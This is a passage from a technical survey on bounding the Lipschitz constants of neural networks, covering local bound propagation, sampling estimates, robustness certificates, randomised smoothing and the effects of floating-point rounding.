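According to Kuang and colleagues, Biertümpfel and co-authors (2026) run the semidefinite program inside an exponential-time search to recover some of the information it discards. Other researchers have recently reorganised the program to handle larger networks. Xu and Sivaranjani describe some methods that split the sparse matrix into smaller overlapping ones, and others that turn the semidefinite constraint into an eigenvalue problem suited to ordinary deep-learning software.

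Abdeen and colleagues report training with Lipschitz constraints on ImageNet, a dataset of photographs far larger and more detailed than MNIST. To reach that scale, they replace the joint condition on all layers with a separate condition on each layer. They prove that the best value for a layer is then the square of its spectral norm. Multiplying these values and taking the square root gives the product bound again.

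They reduce the computation further by checking each layer's condition only on randomly chosen low-dimensional subspaces. A matrix can satisfy the condition on a subspace and violate it elsewhere, so this check alone does not certify a bound. Their ImageNet experiments therefore do not show that the tighter semidefinite bounds are practical for networks of that size.

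## Bounds around one input and estimates from samples

A global bound has to cover every combination of slopes that the neurons could have anywhere in the input space. Far fewer combinations can occur near a single input. If a ReLU neuron's input is 5 at some image, it stays positive for all sufficiently similar images, so the neuron's slope is 1 throughout a small ball around that image. If its input is −5, its slope is 0 throughout the ball. A local bound therefore needs worst-case slopes only for the neurons that can switch within the ball.

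### Bound propagation on two neurons

Bound propagation finds the undecided neurons by passing intervals through the network. Take

f(x₁, x₂) = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ + 1) + 3 · ReLU(x₁ − x₂ − 1)

around the input (1, 1), and measure distance in the ℓ∞ norm, so that a ball is a box. With radius 1, the calculation runs as follows:

1. **Input box.** Both x₁ and x₂ lie between 0 and 2.
2. **Ranges before the activations.** The first neuron's input, x₁ + x₂ + 1, lies between 1 and 5. The second neuron's input, x₁ − x₂ − 1, lies between −3 and 1.
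3. **Slope intervals.** The first neuron is always on, so its slope s₁ is 1. The second can switch, so its slope s₂ may be anything from 0 to 1.
4. **Jacobian.** The two partial derivatives are s₁ + 3s₂ and s₁ − 3s₂. They lie in [1, 4] and [−2, 1].
5. **Norm.** The ℓ∞ constant of a function with one output is the largest sum of the absolute derivatives, so it is at most 4 + 2 = 6.

The result depends on the radius:

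| Radius | s₁ | s₂ | Propagated bound | True local constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 to 1 | 6 | 6 |
| 2 | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 | 7 | 6 |

The product bound in this norm is 2 × 4 = 8 at every radius. The propagated bound is 2 in the smallest box, but it rises as more neurons can switch on or off within the box. Beyond radius 1.5 both neurons can switch, and the bound stays at 7 however much larger the box gets, so 7 is also a global bound.

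The bound exceeds the true constant because step 5 combines extremes that cannot occur together. The first derivative reaches 4 only if the first neuron is on, and the second reaches −3 only if that neuron is off. In a deep network, such errors build up at every layer.

### Keeping track of shared slopes

*RecurJac* (Zhang, Zhang and Hsieh, 2018) reduces these errors by using the signs of derivatives. Its algorithm works backwards from the output and bounds the derivative of the output with respect to each hidden neuron. If that derivative is certain to be positive or negative, the signs of the weights determine the neuron's worst-case slope. The algorithm fixes the slope at that value and multiplies the two neighbouring weight matrices, which leaves a network with one layer fewer. It then repeats this step on the shorter network. Only neurons whose derivative could have either sign still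 need a separate worst case.

An earlier method, Fast-Lip, takes a separate worst case at every layer. Zhang and colleagues compared their method with Fast-Lip on networks for MNIST and CIFAR-10, including a ten-layer CIFAR-10 network with up to 2,048 neurons per layer. In small ℓ∞ balls, their bounds were much lower than Fast-Lip's, sometimes by a few orders of magnitude. As the radius grew, their bounds levelled off at a global value that was still orders of magnitude below the product bound. On the CIFAR-10 network, computing one bound took 10.5 seconds on a single processor core, compared with 2.4 seconds for Fast-Lip. Running their algorithm forwards from the input gave slightly tighter bounds in some cases but took hours.

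Zhang and colleagues also show that moving from the centre of a ball changes the output by at most the integral of the local constant over the radius. This bound can be tighter than the constant for the whole ball multiplied by its radius. In the two-neuron example, the local constant is 2 up to radius 0.5 and 6 from there to radius 1. Moving a distance of 1 from the centre can therefore change the output by at most 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 6 = 4, whereas multiplying the constant for the whole ball by its radius gives 6. The true maximum is 3.

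Shi and co-authors showed in *Efficiently Computing Local Lipschitz Constants of Neural Networks via Bound Propagation* that RecurJac is a special case of a more accurate method. Suppose a derivative J lies between −1.5 and 1.5, and the algorithm has to multiply it by an undecided slope s from 0 to 1. RecurJac records only that sJ lies between −1.5 and 1.5. But if J is −1.5, sJ cannot be positive. The tighter method keeps this connection by bounding sJ with two sloping lines:

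0.5J − 0.75 ≤ sJ ≤ 0.5J + 0.75.

At J = −1.5 the upper line gives exactly 0. Shi and co-authors proved that no other pair of straight lines is tighter.

They bound absolute values in the same way. At radius 2 in the two-neuron example, the derivative with respect to the second input, J₂ = s₁ − 3s₂, lies in [−3, 1], so |J₂| is at most 1.5 − 0.5J₂. Adding the derivative with respect to the first input, s₁ + 3s₂, to this bound gives 1.5 + 0.5s₁ + 4.5s₂, which is at most 6.5. This is tighter than the earlier bound of 7 but still above the true value of 6.

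Branch and bound can remove the remaining error. It picks an undecided neuron, computes one bound with the neuron off and another with it on, and keeps the larger. If the first neuron in the example is off, the derivatives are 3s₂ and −3s₂, so their absolute values sum to at most 6. If it is on, the bound is 4 + 2 = 6, as in step 5. The two cases together prove that 6 is the exact constant. With many undecided neurons the number of cases can grow exponentially, so Shi and co-authors repeatedly split the case with the loosest bound, choose the neuron that is expected to improve the bound most, and stop after a time limit. The largest bound among the remaining cases is valid whenever they stop.

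The following table gives their average ℓ∞ bounds around the first 100 test images of each dataset. TinyImageNet is a smaller version of ImageNet. Results with branching, which was used only for the MNIST networks, are in brackets.

| Network | Product bound | RecurJac's relaxation | Sloping lines |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 3 layers, fully connected | 3,257 | 1,091 | 688 (397) |
| MNIST, 4 layers, convolutional | 80,240 | 12,515 | 5,473 (5,459) |
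| CIFAR-10, 4 layers | 1.71 million | 79,275 | 18,638 |
| CIFAR-10, 6 layers | 365 million | 12.5 million | 1.05 million |
| TinyImageNet, 4 layers | 1.51 million | 24,032 | 4,557 |
| TinyImageNet, 6 layers | 87.1 million | 714,189 | 25,096 |

The bounds for the CIFAR-10 and TinyImageNet networks took between 11 and 137 seconds to compute. Branching lowered the bound by 42% on the fully connected MNIST network but by less than 1% on the convolutional one. Even the improved bounds can be too large to be useful. For example, a constant of 1.05 million guarantees only that changing every input coordinate by 0.001 moves a score by no more than about 1,000.

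The same experiments on small networks show that an exact method stopped early can give a looser bound than the product bound. For a three-layer network with 16 inputs and 64 neurons per hidden layer, LipMIP's mixed-integer program had proved a bound of only 102.6 after 1,000 seconds, while the product bound is 33.0. Sloping lines with branching gave 16.3 in about 14 seconds.

If the interval for a derivative contains only positive values, the output increases with that input. On a network that predicts whether a person has a high income, Shi and co-authors proved that the score rises with weekly working hours for 98 of 100 test cases, compared with 95 using RecurJac. Zhang and colleagues used the intervals to rule out points where the gradient is zero. The radius within which they could do this shrank as the depth of their MNIST networks increased from 2 to 10 layers. Looser bounds in deeper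 networks may explain some of that decline, because failing to rule out such a point does not prove that one exists.

### Local bounds in Euclidean distance

ECLipsE-Gen-Local adds local information to the layer-by-layer semidefinite method. ECLipsE encloses the possible changes in each layer in an ellipsoid, and Xu and Sivaranjani use that ellipsoid to derive a Lipschitz bound for the input of each neuron in the next layer. The algorithm multiplies this bound by the radius of the ball to get a range around that input's value at the centre. It then replaces the global slope interval with the slopes possible in that range and computes the next ellipsoid.

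Smooth activations benefit too, although their slopes are never fixed. If the input of a tanh neuron stays between 2 and 3, its slope lies between about 0.010 and 0.071 instead of 0 and 1. Xu and Sivaranjani proved that narrowing a slope interval never worsens the bound from the full semidefinite program.

They tested the method on a randomly generated leaky ReLU network with 30 layers of 128 neurons, in balls with radii from 5 down to 1/3125. The product bound was 3.07 × 10¹⁰, and the Jacobian norm at the centre, a lower bound on the local constant, was 0.0015. The bound from Acc, the most accurate variant, dropped sharply at radius 1/25, and the bound from Fast, which uses one multiplier per layer, dropped sharply at 1/125. Both bounds came close to 0.0015 in the smallest balls, so they were nearly exact there. This is expected because once no neuron can switch, the network is linear on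 the ball and its constant equals the Jacobian norm at the centre.

Xu and Sivaranjani also report bounds more than 10⁷ times lower than LipSDP's for a random network with 40 layers of 100 ELU neurons. The comparison favors their bound because it covers only a ball of radius 1, while LipSDP's is global, and because they split the network into ten-layer pieces for LipSDP and multiplied the results.

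The gain was smaller on a trained network. For an MNIST classifier with three hidden layers of 128 neurons, trained with a penalty on its derivatives, the average certified radius was 6.14 times larger with local bounds than with the product bound. When the ball is large, Xu and Sivaranjani recommend a global method, because the local bound is then hardly better and takes more computation.

### Estimating the constant from samples

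Sampling does not require knowing the network's weights. The simplest method draws pairs of inputs and keeps the largest slope between them. It works poorly when the input has many dimensions, because a random direction is rarely close to that of the gradient. For a function with one output and a d-dimensional input, the slope in a random direction has a root-mean-square value of ‖∇f‖/√d. MNIST images have 784 pixels, so for two nearby images that differ in a random direction, this value is 1/28 of the gradient norm.

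If backpropagation is available, sampling the gradient norm is better because it already accounts for the steepest direction. Like the largest slope, the largest norm found approaches the local constant from below.

In the two-neuron example with radius 0.55, the second neuron is on only in a corner triangle that covers 0.41% of the box. The gradient norm is 6 in the triangle and at most 2 elsewhere. A sample of 100 random gradients has a 66% chance of missing the triangle. The estimate is then 2, a third of the true constant.

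A third method is to search for the input with the largest gradient norm. Luo and colleagues do this for a twice-differentiable network with Adam, a standard optimiser. They also checked their constants for activation functions numerically, by maximising derivatives. The search can stop at a local maximum. If σ is the sigmoid, the function σ(z) + 20σ(z − 30) has slope 5 near z = 30, but a search that starts at z = 2 and takes small steps ends near 0, where the slope is 0.25. The gradient of a ReLU network is constant between corners, so the gradient norm has derivative 0 at almost every input and gives the optimiser no direction to follow.

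Nazarov, Gehret and colleagues (2025), in *Stochastic Sample Approximations of (Local) Moduli of Continuity*, direct the samples without differentiating the gradient norm. Their algorithm divides the input region into boxes and gives each a score:

(largest norm found in the box) + c · s · √(ln(t + 1)/n).

Here t is the number of samples so far, n is the number in the box, s measures the spread of their norms, and c controls how much the algorithm explores. The algorithm samples from the box with the highest score and occasionally cuts that box in half. In tests with 60,000 gradients per run, the algorithm found larger norms than uniform sampling did, while a fixed grid of boxes gave no clear benefit.

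On untrained networks with hidden layers of 64 neurons, estimates from 50,000 gradients stayed close to LipMIP's exact values. Within 60 seconds, sampling could handle 11 hidden layers, LipSDP 9 and LipMIP 3. Nazarov and colleagues conclude that their estimates improve on LipSDP, whose bound was at least 356% higher on one MNIST network. But they had no exact value for that network, so the gap does not show which number is further from the true Lipschitz constant.

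They also state that the estimate converges to the true constant because the algorithm always has a positive chance of sampling every part of the region. The score as printed does not ensure this. Suppose the slope is 2 throughout the left half of an interval and 1 in the right half, except on a short stretch where it is 6. If the first eleven samples from the right half miss that stretch, their spread is 0, so the right half's score stays at 1. The left half always scores at least 2, so the algorithm never samples the right half again. ReLU networks are prone to this problem because their gradients are constant over whole regions. An exploration term that does not vanish with the spread would solve it.

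### Extreme values and the dispute over CLEVER

Wood and Zhang proposed in 1996 to correct for the shortfall of sampled slopes with extreme value theory, which describes how the maximum of many random draws behaves. If the draws have a finite upper limit a, and the distribution of their maximum settles into a stable shape as the number of draws grows, that shape is a reverse Weibull distribution:

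P(maximum ≤ y) = exp(−((a − y)/b)^c) for y ≤ a.

The method draws many batches, keeps the largest slope in each, fits a, b and c to these maxima, and uses the fitted endpoint a as the estimate. For x² on [−3, 3], the absolute derivative at a random point is uniformly distributed between 0 and 6. The largest of 100 such values averages 5.94, and its distribution is close to a reverse Weibull with a = 6, b = 0.06 and c = 1. A good fit therefore recovers the constant of 6, although no sample reaches it. Unlike the largest sample, the fitted endpoint can also exceed the true constant.

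CLEVER, a robustness score that Weng and co-authors introduced in 2018, applies this idea to classifiers. It samples gradients of the difference between two class scores in a ball around an input, fits the distribution to the batch maxima, and divides the margin by the estimated local constant. The result estimates how far an attacker must move the input to change the predicted class, and it is too large if the estimated constant is too low. RecurJac, a paper co-written by Zhang and Hsieh, who also worked on CLEVER, acknowledges that the fitted value can still be too low, especially with many inputs. In the two-neuron example at radius 0.55, this can happen if every batch misses the steep corner, because all the maxima are then equal and the fit has no variation from which to extrapolate.

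Goodfellow objected in 2018 that an estimate of a bound is not a bound, and that gradient masking makes CLEVER overstate robustness. A model masks its gradients when they are uninformative even though small changes to the input can change the prediction. For example, a classifier might first round each pixel to the nearest multiple of 0.1. Its gradient is 0 at almost every input, so CLEVER estimates a local constant of 0 and returns the largest distance it allows. An attacker can still change the prediction by moving pixels across a rounding threshold.

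The CLEVER team replied that their theory assumes a classifier with a finite Lipschitz constant, which a function with jumps does not have. They also extended the method to such models by replacing the gradient of the rounding step with the gradient of a smooth approximation.

The reply answers the objection to the theory, but the practical problem remains. Suppose the rounding function has one input and we replace each jump with a ramp 10⁻⁹ wide. Its Lipschitz constant is then 10⁸, which is finite as the theory requires, but the ramps cover only one part in 10⁸ of the input range. Half a million random samples would miss all of them with a probability of more than 99%. The substitute gradient helps only if the evaluator knows which step masks the gradient.

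### How many samples are enough

The number of samples needed depends on how much of the region is steep. If the gradient norm exceeds some value on a share p of the region, N independent uniform samples all miss that part with probability (1 − p)^N, which is at most e^(−pN). To find it with probability at least 1 − δ, it is enough to draw

N ≥ ln(1/δ)/p

samples. For the corner that covers 0.41% of the box, a 99% chance takes about 1,115 samples. In a ten-dimensional box with the same side length, a corner with edges of the same length would cover only about 10⁻¹⁷ of the volume, and finding it would take more than 4 × 10¹⁷ samples.

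In practice p is unknown. If the gradient changes by at most B per unit of distance, the number of samples needed to come within ε of the largest gradient norm can grow like (B/ε)^d, as it does for the gradient grids used on kernel functions. Without such a limit, no number of samples is enough for every function, because the steep part can be arbitrarily small.

Samples do support a weaker statement without any assumption about the function. If gradients are computed at 4,603 random points, there is 99% confidence that at most 0.1% of the region has a larger gradient norm than the largest one found. This is weak evidence about changes in the output, because the rounding classifier has gradient 0 almost everywhere and its output can still change. Adding random noise and measuring the outputs is a better way to learn how a model responds to it.

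A sampled estimate can disprove a false bound. It can also show that a certified bound is nearly exact, if the two are close, as they were for ECLipsE-Gen-Local in small balls. Sampling can also help compare versions of a model during training, provided none of them masks its gradients. It cannot replace a certified bound against an attacker, who can search for the inputs that random sampling is likely to miss.

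## From a Lipschitz bound to a guarantee of robustness

Dividing a classifier's margin by a suitable multiple of a Lipschitz bound gives a certified radius. The right multiple depends on the norm.

### The margin theorem

Suppose the scores F(x) have Lipschitz constant at most L, with the ℓp norm measuring both the inputs and the vector of scores. If the margin at x is m, no change of the input shorter than

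m / (L · 2^(1/q)), where 1/p + 1/q = 1,

can alter the prediction. Brau and colleagues state the theorem in this form, and the proof is short. Let δ be a change that allows some class j to catch up with the predicted class c. If the score of c falls by a and the score of j rises by b, then a + b ≥ m, because c led by at least m. Hölder's inequality gives

a + b ≤ 2^(1/q) · (|a|^p + |b|^p)^(1/p) ≤ 2^(1/q) · ‖F(x + δ) − F(x)‖ ≤ 2^(1/q) · L‖δ‖.

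So δ is at least as long as the stated radius. At exactly that length the two scores can tie.

The factor 2^(1/q) is 1 for the ℓ₁ norm, √2 for the Euclidean norm and 2 for ℓ∞. It is largest for ℓ∞ because both scores can change by L‖δ‖ at once, whereas in ℓ₁ the sizes of their changes can add up to at most L‖δ‖. For the Euclidean norm and a margin of 0.8, the certified radius is 0.8/√2 ≈ 0.566 when L = 1 and 0.028 when L = 20.

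The theorem can give a smaller radius than necessary even when L is exact, because adding the same function to every score can raise L without changing the prediction. Bounding the difference between two scores directly avoids this and removes the factor 2^(1/q). Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025), in *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*, do this by multiplying the norms of all layers except the last by ‖w_c − w_j‖, where w_c and w_j are the rows of the last weight matrix for the two classes. If those rows are (1, 0) and (0.9, 0.1), their difference has length 0.141, whereas √2 times the spectral norm of the matrix is 1.905. For the same margin, bounding the difference directly gives a radius about 13 times larger.

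The certified radius is a lower bound on the distance from x to the decision boundary, where two classes tie. For linear scores, bounding the Lipschitz constants of the score differences gives exactly that distance. Certified robust accuracy at radius ε is the share of test inputs that the model classifies correctly and whose certified radius is at least ε. It is a lower bound on the share that the model would classify correctly under every attack of size ε.

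### A constant that holds near one input

The certificate needs the Lipschitz constant only on the inputs it covers. Hein and Andriushchenko (2017), in *Formal Guarantees on the Robustness of a Classifier against Adversarial Manipulation*, used this to prove a local version. For each rival class j, let m_j be the lead of the predicted class over j, and let K_j(R) be the Lipschitz constant of that lead on the ball of radius R around x. The prediction cannot change within

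max over R of min{R, smallest value of m_j / K_j(R) over all j}.

The first R in the braces is needed because K_j(R) does not bound the slope outside the ball. Their proof integrates the gradient along the segment from x to the changed input, as in the derivative theorem, and assumes continuously differentiable scores. *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2018), the paper that introduced CLEVER, assumes only Lipschitz continuity, so its version also covers ReLU networks.

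The two-neuron function f from the previous section equals 3 at (1, 1). Its ℓ∞ constant is 2 in balls up to radius 0.5 around that point and 6 in larger ones. Suppose a classifier predicts class A when f exceeds 2.2, so the lead at (1, 1) is 0.8. The global constant certifies a radius of 0.8/6 ≈ 0.13. The local constant with R = 0.5 certifies a radius of 0.8/2 = 0.4, which is the exact distance to the boundary.

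With a threshold of 1.4, the lead is 1.6. The distance 1.6/2 = 0.8 lies outside the ball where the constant 2 is valid, so the theorem certifies only 0.5. Zhang and colleagues' method of integrating the local constant over the radius improves this to 0.6, because the lead can shrink by at most 0.5 × 2 + 0.1 × 6 = 1.6 over that distance. The true distance is 0.8.

Hein and Andriushchenko argue that a global constant is the wrong measure for a good classifier, whose scores should be nearly flat within each class and steep only between classes. Suppose the sign of a single score determines the class, and the score rises with slope 20 across a zone 0.1 wide, from a constant −1 on one side to a constant 1 on the other. For an input at distance 1 from the zone, the global constant gives a certified radius of 1/20 = 0.05, while the local theorem gives 1.

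This objection is to the choice of scores, and a different choice can remove it. The signed distance to the same boundary gives the same predictions. Its Lipschitz constant is 1 and its absolute value at each input is the distance to the boundary, so the radius certified by the global constant is exactly that distance. Brau and colleagues call a classifier with such a score a signed distance classifier.

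Hein and Andriushchenko compared certificates based on global and local Lipschitz constants for networks with one hidden layer of 1,024 neurons. They bounded the local constant by limiting each neuron's slope to the values it can take within the ball. The radius certified with the global constant averaged 21% to 69% of the local one on MNIST and 13% to 24% on CIFAR-10, depending on the training method. They concluded that global constants would be too coarse for deep networks. Later work contradicts that conclusion for networks trained to keep their constants small. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, reports a certified robust accuracy of 95.4% on MNIST at Euclidean radius 0.3 for a network with at least eight hidden layers, using only global constants.

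**Kernel classifiers.** If the score of class j is Σᵣ αⱼᵣk(xᵣ, ·), the lead of class c over class j is a kernel function with weights βᵣ = α_cr − αⱼᵣ. The squared norm of its gradient at y is

Σᵣₛ βᵣβₛ⟨∇k(xᵣ, y), ∇k(xₛ, y)⟩.

For the Gaussian kernel, Hein and Andriushchenko bound each term separately over the ball. They call the result "not very tight", because no single y reaches the worst case for every term. The global kernel bounds can be better. For example, if the class is decided by the sign of the earlier function with γ = 1, centres 0 and 1 and weights (1, −1), the function's value at x = 0 is 0.393 and the boundary is at x = 0.5.

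| Bound on the slope | Certified radius at x = 0 |
|---|---|
| Local, term by term | 0.319 |
| Coefficient bound | 0.324 |
| Norm bound | 0.444 |
| True distance | 0.5 |

The norm bound is tighter because it accounts for the cancellation between the two bumps. The term-by-term bound ignores much of that cancellation, which here loosens it more than restricting the search to a ball tightens it.

### What the choice of norm costs

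A certificate in one norm can be weak in another. A 32-by-32 colour image has 3,072 values, usually scaled to between 0 and 1. Changing every value by 8/255, a standard test in the ℓ∞ norm, moves the image a Euclidean distance of √3072 × 8/255 ≈ 1.74. A common radius for Euclidean certificates on such images is 36/255 ≈ 0.14, about a twelfth of that distance.

This certificate covers a simultaneous change of about 0.141/√3072 ≈ 0.0025 in every value. One brightness level of an 8-bit image is 1/255 ≈ 0.0039, so the certificate does not cover a change of one level in every value. It does cover a change of 36 levels in a single value, or of one level in up to 1,296 values. For larger images, Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, note that a Euclidean radius of 1 allows one pixel to change by 255 levels or 1,000 pixels by 8.

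A Euclidean radius r guarantees an ℓ∞ radius of r/√d for inputs with d values. With this conversion, *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers* (2019) reports 68.2% certified robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 for changes of up to 2/255 per value, which have Euclidean length at most 0.435. For ImageNet, the same paper treats a Euclidean radius of 1.5 as enough for 1/255 per value. The required radius is about 1.52, so a radius of 1.5 guarantees slightly less than 1/255 per value.

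The factor √d is a worst case. If a score depends on only one pixel value, its Euclidean and ℓ∞ constants are equal, and converting the radius would make it 55 times smaller than necessary. Computing the constant in the norm of the expected attack avoids this.

The size of the radius also depends on the units of the input. Many image classifiers first divide each colour channel by its standard deviation. If the standard deviation is 0.25 for every channel, a radius of 0.4 for the rescaled values is 0.1 for the original ones.

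### Smoothing with random noise

Randomised smoothing gives a known Lipschitz constant without any analysis of the network. It builds a new classifier from a base classifier by adding normally distributed noise of standard deviation σ to every input value and returning the class that the base classifier chooses most often. Let p(x) be the probability that the base classifier assigns x plus noise to a given class. The distributions of noisy inputs around two nearby points overlap almost entirely, so p cannot change abruptly even if the base classifier's output does.

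When σ = 1, the derivative of p in a direction u of length 1 is the average of X·u over the noise X, with X·u counted as zero whenever the base classifier does not choose the class. For a given p, this average is largest when the classifier chooses the class for exactly the noise with the highest X·u. Its boundary is then a plane perpendicular to u, and the average equals the standard normal density at Φ⁻¹(p), where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. By the chain rule, the slope of Φ⁻¹(p(x)) is the slope of p divided by that density, so it is at most 1. For general σ, the Lipschitz constant of Φ⁻¹(p(x)) is at most 1/σ.

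If the most likely class has probability p_A and the runner-up has p_B, their transformed probabilities can approach each other at a rate of at most 2/σ. The prediction is therefore constant within

R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)).

Cohen and colleagues proved that no radius larger than R can be guaranteed from these two probabilities alone. For any change to the input longer than R, some base classifier with the same probabilities makes the smoothed prediction switch. If the base classifier is linear and has two classes, R is the exact distance from the input to the decision boundary.

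The transform matters when p_A is close to 1. The untransformed probability also has a Lipschitz constant, 1/(σ√(2π)) ≈ 0.40/σ. (*Provably Robust Deep Learning* gives 0.80/σ, which is valid but twice as large as necessary.) With two classes and p_A = 0.99, the untransformed probability certifies a radius of 1.23σ and the transformed one 2.33σ. As p_A approaches 1, the untransformed radius approaches 1.25σ, while the transformed radius grows without limit.

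In practice nobody knows p_A exactly, so Cohen and colleagues estimate it by sampling:

1. Classify 100 noisy copies of the input and take the most frequent class as the candidate.
2. Classify another 100,000 copies and compute a lower confidence limit on the candidate's probability, with a 0.1% chance of error.
3. If the limit is above 1/2, return σ times its inverse normal transform as the radius. Otherwise abstain.

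Certification took 15 seconds per image on CIFAR-10 and 110 seconds on ImageNet. Large radii need many more samples. With 100,000 noisy copies of an image, the method can certify a radius of at most 3.81σ, even for a classifier that always gives the same prediction. Reaching 4σ takes about 218,000 samples, all with the same prediction, and reaching 5σ takes about 24 million.

A larger σ extends the radius, but the noise also hides the content of the image. Cohen and colleagues therefore trained the base network on noisy images and chose σ separately for each target radius. On ImageNet, certified robust accuracy was 49% at radius 0.5, 37% at 1 and 12% at 3. Accuracy without an attack fell from 67% for the model used at radius 0.5 to 44% for the one used at radius 3.

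The guarantee is probabilistic because the confidence limit can be wrong. With a 0.1% error rate, certifying 10,000 images could produce ten false certificates on average. Predictions are also estimated from samples, and the classifier abstains when the vote is too close. The ImageNet classifier abstained on 12% of inputs with 100 samples per prediction and on 1% with 10,000. An attacker who stays just inside the certified radius can make it abstain much more often by pushing the vote close to a tie. The certificate covers only the smoothed classifier, not the base network run by itself.

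### From finitely many checks to every point

In regression, where there is no margin, an input error of at most ε changes the output by at most Lε. A Lipschitz constant can also extend checks at chosen points to a whole region. Suppose a model of a machine has an error of at most 0.1 at points spaced 0.01 apart, and the error function has Lipschitz constant 5. Every input in between is within 0.005 of a checked point, so the error is at most 0.1 + 5 × 0.005 = 0.125 everywhere.

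Control engineers need such guarantees when a controller relies on a learned model, often a Gaussian process. This is a random function whose values at any finite set of inputs follow a joint normal distribution, with covariances given by a kernel. Given measurements of an unknown function f, the model predicts f(x) with a mean μ(x) and a standard deviation s(x). At any single input x, f(x) lies within 2.58 s(x) of μ(x) with probability 99%. Safety requires a bound that holds simultaneously at all of the infinitely many inputs the controller may visit.

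Lederer and co-authors addressed this in 2019 with a grid argument:

1. Choose M grid points so that every input is within a distance τ of one of them.
2. At each grid point, the error exceeds √β · s with probability at most e^(−β/2). With β = 2 ln(M/δ), the limit therefore holds at all grid points together with probability at least 1 − δ.
3. Between grid points, let f and μ change at their greatest possible rates, L_f and L_μ, and let ω(τ) be the most that s can change over a distance τ.

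With probability at least 1 − δ, every input x then satisfies

|f(x) − μ(x)| ≤ √β · s(x) + (L_f + L_μ)τ + √β · ω(τ).

The kernel bounds give L_μ, since μ is a weighted sum of kernel functions. They also give ω(τ), because the standard deviation s(x) is the distance from the image of x under the feature map to a fixed subspace (of an enlarged space if the measurements are noisy), so it changes no faster than the feature map does.

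The grid is used only in the proof, and nobody has to compute anything at its points, so a fine grid is practical. For δ = 1% and a grid of 1,000 points on an interval of length 1, √β is 4.80. With the same spacing in ten dimensions, the grid has 10³⁰ points, far too many to evaluate, but √β rises only to 12.1.

The guarantee can fail if f is not a typical draw from the chosen Gaussian process. Suppose f(x) = sin(2πx) and all the measurements are at whole numbers, where f is 0. A Gaussian process with a Gaussian kernel much wider than 1 then predicts 0 everywhere with a tiny standard deviation, although the true error reaches 1 a quarter of the way from one measurement to the next. The bound also needs L_f. For smooth enough kernels, the same assumption about f gives an upper bound on L_f that holds with high probability. Measured slopes alone don't give such a bound, because f may be steepest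 where no slope was measured.

Other error bounds treat f as a fixed function and assume that its RKHS norm is at most a known number B. If the measurements are noise-free, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality then gives |f(x) − μ(x)| ≤ B · s(x) at every x. This bound needs no grid and is not probabilistic. Fiedler (2025), in *Contributions to Kernel Methods in Systems and Control*, calls the need to know B in advance a severe practical limitation. Measurements can show that a proposed B is too small but not that it is large enough, since f may vary more where nobody has measured it. Fiedler proposes using geometric knowledge about the function instead. This is also an assumption, but an engineer may find it easier to defend a claim about the function's shape than a bound on its RKHS norm.

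### Rounding errors

The theorems above assume exact arithmetic, but computers round almost every result. Rounding can invalidate a certificate if it occurs in the program that computes the certificate or in the network that the certificate describes.

Errors in the certifying program are the easier ones to remove. Tobler and colleagues examined a certifier by Leino and co-authors and found two programming mistakes, as well as rounding that could reduce the computed Lipschitz constant to 0. One mistake affected networks with very small weights. They rescaled a network's layers without meaningfully changing its constants and obtained a reported certified robust accuracy of 98.42% on MNIST at radius 1.58. They then found adversarial examples within that radius for 8,682 of the 10,000 test images.

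They replaced the program with one that uses exact fractions and Gram iteration, which approaches the spectral norm from above, and verified the code with a proof-checking tool. Murray reports that bounding the layer norms of a CIFAR-10 network with exact fractions took tens of hours. His own version, which uses double precision and tracks its rounding error, took 19.5 seconds. For certified radii more generally, *Getting a-Round Guarantees* (2022) recommends interval arithmetic with outward rounding.

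A certifier that is correct in exact arithmetic can still be wrong about a network that runs with rounding. In 32-bit floating point, numbers near 1,000,000 are 0.0625 apart. Adding 1,000,000 to 0.031 and then subtracting it gives 0, but the same steps turn 0.032 into 0.0625. These steps compute the identity in exact arithmetic, but with rounding the function has a jump and therefore no finite Lipschitz constant.

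Murray tested whether Lipschitz bounds are loose enough to absorb such errors. For three ordinarily trained networks, he found false certificates only at radii between about 4 × 10⁻⁸ and 2 × 10⁻⁶. At the standard radii, he found none for any test image. He then gave the networks large biases that cancel in exact arithmetic but magnify rounding errors. Their accuracy fell by less than two percentage points, yet he disproved 0.25% of the certificates on MNIST, 2.5% on Fashion-MNIST and 7.9% on CIFAR-10. A user who certifies a network from an untrusted source therefore cannot rely on rounding errors being small.

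His remedy adds a term, E, to the condition for a certificate. The lead over each rival class must now exceed K · ε + E, where K is the Lipschitz bound on that lead and E bounds the effect of rounding at x and at every input within ε of it. A second version tightens E by measuring how much the network's outputs differ between an ordinary run and a more precise one. The table gives certified robust accuracy as a percentage. EMNIST is a dataset of handwritten characters.

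| Dataset | Ignoring rounding | Including rounding | With measurements |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 95.40 | 95.17 | 95.31 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 79.54 | 78.47 | 79.08 |
| EMNIST, 62 classes | 75.37 | 74.54 | 75.01 |
| EMNIST, 47 classes | 71.25 | 68.33 | 70.06 |
| CIFAR-10 | 35.95 | 16.96 | 27.52 |

The loss on CIFAR-10 is large because the rounding term depends on the size of the inputs, while Kε depends on the size of the change. CIFAR-10 inputs can be about 207 times as long as the certified radius, compared with 35 times for the 62-class EMNIST network, which has the same architecture. In 16-bit arithmetic the method certifies nothing. A proof assistant checked Murray's theorems but not the Python program that produced these results. The program handles only fully connected ReLU networks.

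Randomised smoothing has the same weakness, even though it makes no assumption about the base network. In *Sound Randomized Smoothing in Floating-Point Arithmetic*, Voráček and Hein (2022) constructed a case in which the standard procedure certifies a radius of 1.26 although an adversarial example lies at distance 0.8. They give a corrected procedure for inputs with a fixed set of possible values, such as 8-bit images. It runs at essentially the same speed, and its certificates for the image classifiers they tested were very similar to the uncorrected ones.

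### What a certificate leaves out

A certificate shows that a prediction is stable, not that it is correct. If a model confidently misclassifies an image, the certificate guarantees the same wrong prediction for every image within the certified radius. A classifier that always gives the same answer has an infinite certified radius at every input, but on a test set with ten equally common classes, its certified robust accuracy is 10% at every radius.

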